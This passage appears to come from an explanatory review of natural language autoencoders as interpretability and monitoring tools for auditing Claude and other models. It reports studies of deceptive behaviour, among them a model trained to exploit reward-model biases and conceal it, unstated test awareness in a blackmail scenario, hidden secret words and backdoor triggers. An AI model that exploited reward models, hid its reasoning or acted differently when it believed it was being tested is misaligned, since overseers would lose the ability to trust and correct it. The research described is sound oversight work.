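This objective doesn't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the finished explanations contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

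The explanations also became more informative. The researchers used five tests in which they knew what an internal state should contain, and scores rose during training in all three models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in the score for Opus 4.6's explanations on one classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests show that training improves an NLA but not that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

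### What did the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 find?

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and well before the model answered in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples. These examples strongly support the explanations because the training data is a separate source of evidence.

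The audit also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, the researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4% (2 of 50 sessions), and both were about designing evaluations.

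If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake, so results only slightly above 5% are weak evidence of awareness. The measure can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model stated openly, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

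The measure did respond as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an internal state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked would respond the same way. This objection works well against the realism edits but less well against the steering, because the researchers derived the steering vectors by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not.

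### Why did NLAs help where SAE features did not?

The auditing benchmark allows a direct comparison with SAE features. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents, which attribute 52 biases to all reward models (models that score answers during training). One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors of reward models.

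Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the target's training data, which earlier tools had not done reliably. SAEs did not reliably help in any setup. The researchers had trained both tools on general data that did not include the invented documents. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so even perfect descriptions of its features would not have included that idea. An NLA can combine familiar words to describe something that has no feature in the SAE.

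The result has several limitations:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents. It may have been recalling them instead of reading them from the internal state. An auditor can use the clue either way, but it is weaker evidence that explanations describe internal states accurately.
- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer quickly and the NLA added nothing.
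- An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not reward models, so an auditor could miss the root cause by choosing the wrong layer.

### How much do the explanations invent?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong more or less often than these claims about the text, which anyone can check.

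Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the errors in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by using a judge model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. One passage came from a Korean language program's announcement, which offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one wrote "likely university setting". Supervising only the last 50 rounds of training worked better, making claims about the text considerably more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness.

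### What does the reconstruction error reveal?

An explanation is also a compression, so it loses information too. The FVE measures how much is lost. If it is 0.7, the reconstructions miss 30% of the variance in the internal states. But like the simulation score of a component's description, the FVE does not show what information is missing.

Suppose that three independent parts account for the variation in a model's internal states: the subject of the text (60%), the grammar around the next word (39%), and whether the model represents itself as being tested (1%). Explanations that convey the first two perfectly but omit the third get a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.99. Explanations that convey the first and third perfectly but omit the grammar get only 0.61. Training therefore favors the first kind, although an auditor would prefer the second.

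Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence of this. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the explanations got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a math problem, although reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that this information did not help reconstruction enough, so other details replaced it.

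A good reconstruction may not require any insight into the model. For NLAs that read the states at 12 consecutive tokens, Bazzani and Mossing trained a separate reconstructor that saw only those 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Copying out a few words could therefore achieve most of that NLA's score. The NLA quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. But it did about as well as the ordinary version on most auditing tests, and Bazzani and Mossing do not consider the quoting a major problem so far.

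Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a text can identify an internal state without describing it correctly. They imagine an explanation with two claims, first that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the state, the second could be false without lowering the score.

This seems right about the score, but researchers can test an explanation in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, an explanation indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house"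 about half the time. The reconstruction score alone could not have shown that the plan affected the output. But Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest for hidden goals and deception, where auditors most need them.

### Do the explanations add anything to the transcript?

An auditor can also just give the transcript to a capable language model. To test whether explanations contain information that a model can't report from the text, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It did better when given explanations of its own internal states than when given the text, with almost every wording of the questions. Its internal states evidently contained information about these facts that it couldn't report. But the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 guessed far better than Qwen3-8B from the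 text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would gain less from the explanations.

The explanations also seem to contain little about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read internal states, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

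Secrets are a better test, because the answer is not in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four models, each fine-tuned in three versions to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though they could sometimes have worked it out from the hints. The result suggests that auditors don't need to train a new NLA for every fine-tuned model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with its finding that NLAs lost little FVE on lightly fine-tuned models.

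### Asking questions instead of reading summaries

An auditor doesn't choose what an NLA mentions, so its description may omit what the auditor wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that answer specific questions about an internal state, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It is trained on questions with known answers, including questions about a hidden system prompt, and to predict the words before or after the point where researchers took the state.

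The main disadvantage of asking questions is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. Asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the reply as a matter of memorable brand names. An NLA is less likely to be led this way because it isn't told what to look for. However, NLA training was not clearly the best preparation for an oracle. The simpler task of reproducing up to 50 preceding tokens from an internal state often worked about as well and took less compute.

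Oracles are also hard to evaluate. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal state and answer from that text alone. It would then get the right answer without revealing anything the model had worked out.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) combines this approach with components. An encoder compresses internal states into a few active concepts, and a decoder has to use those concepts to predict the text that follows. Training needs no labeled examples. Because everything passes through the concepts, researchers can see which ones an answer depended on. But each concept still needs a description, so the problem of having one description per component returns.

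### What is lost in exchange?

An explanation describes the internal state at one position, which many components have contributed to, so if it mentions knitting, a reader can't tell whether the chess component contributed to that. It also doesn't show what the component does on other texts. An auditor who never runs the model on a sock pattern will never see an explanation that mentions one, so the choice of transcripts limits what the auditor finds, as the choice of corpus did before. This matters less for monitoring, where the relevant text is whatever the model is processing at the time, than for predicting behavior that has not happened yet.

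Researchers could partly recover the missing link by removing one component and comparing explanations of the internal state before and after. But removing a single component may change the state too little to affect the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing showed that verbalizers can often name a concept when its vector is added to the model, but only at high strength. Repeating the test with a neuron's output vector, at the strength it reaches on ordinary text, would show whether the before-and-after comparison is practical.

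The explanations don't reveal mechanisms either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nobody can tell which part of an internal state led to a particular claim, and that a verbalizer might infer things the state does not contain. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

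Researchers also have to generate new explanations for every text, which takes a lot of compute. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in real audits.

Averaging the internal states over a stretch of text leaves fewer activations to describe but can dilute the information, just as averaging embeddings hides a rare mode. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on the secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer, and recovery fell steadily as the stretch got longer. They also tried it on cases where Qwen3-8B had invented a record that it couldn't look up. The signs of fabrication ran through the whole invented passage, so averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage.

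### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team tried for years to understand models fully by dividing them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning internal states into text has gone better.

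This is partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has a growing number of real incidents to investigate, and the main question is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An explanation of the model's internal state at that moment addresses this question much more directly than a list of component descriptions.

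Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's production systems, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The evidence on NLAs supports this caution, particularly because their rate of false claims did not fall with training and nobody has measured how often they are wrong about a model's reasoning.
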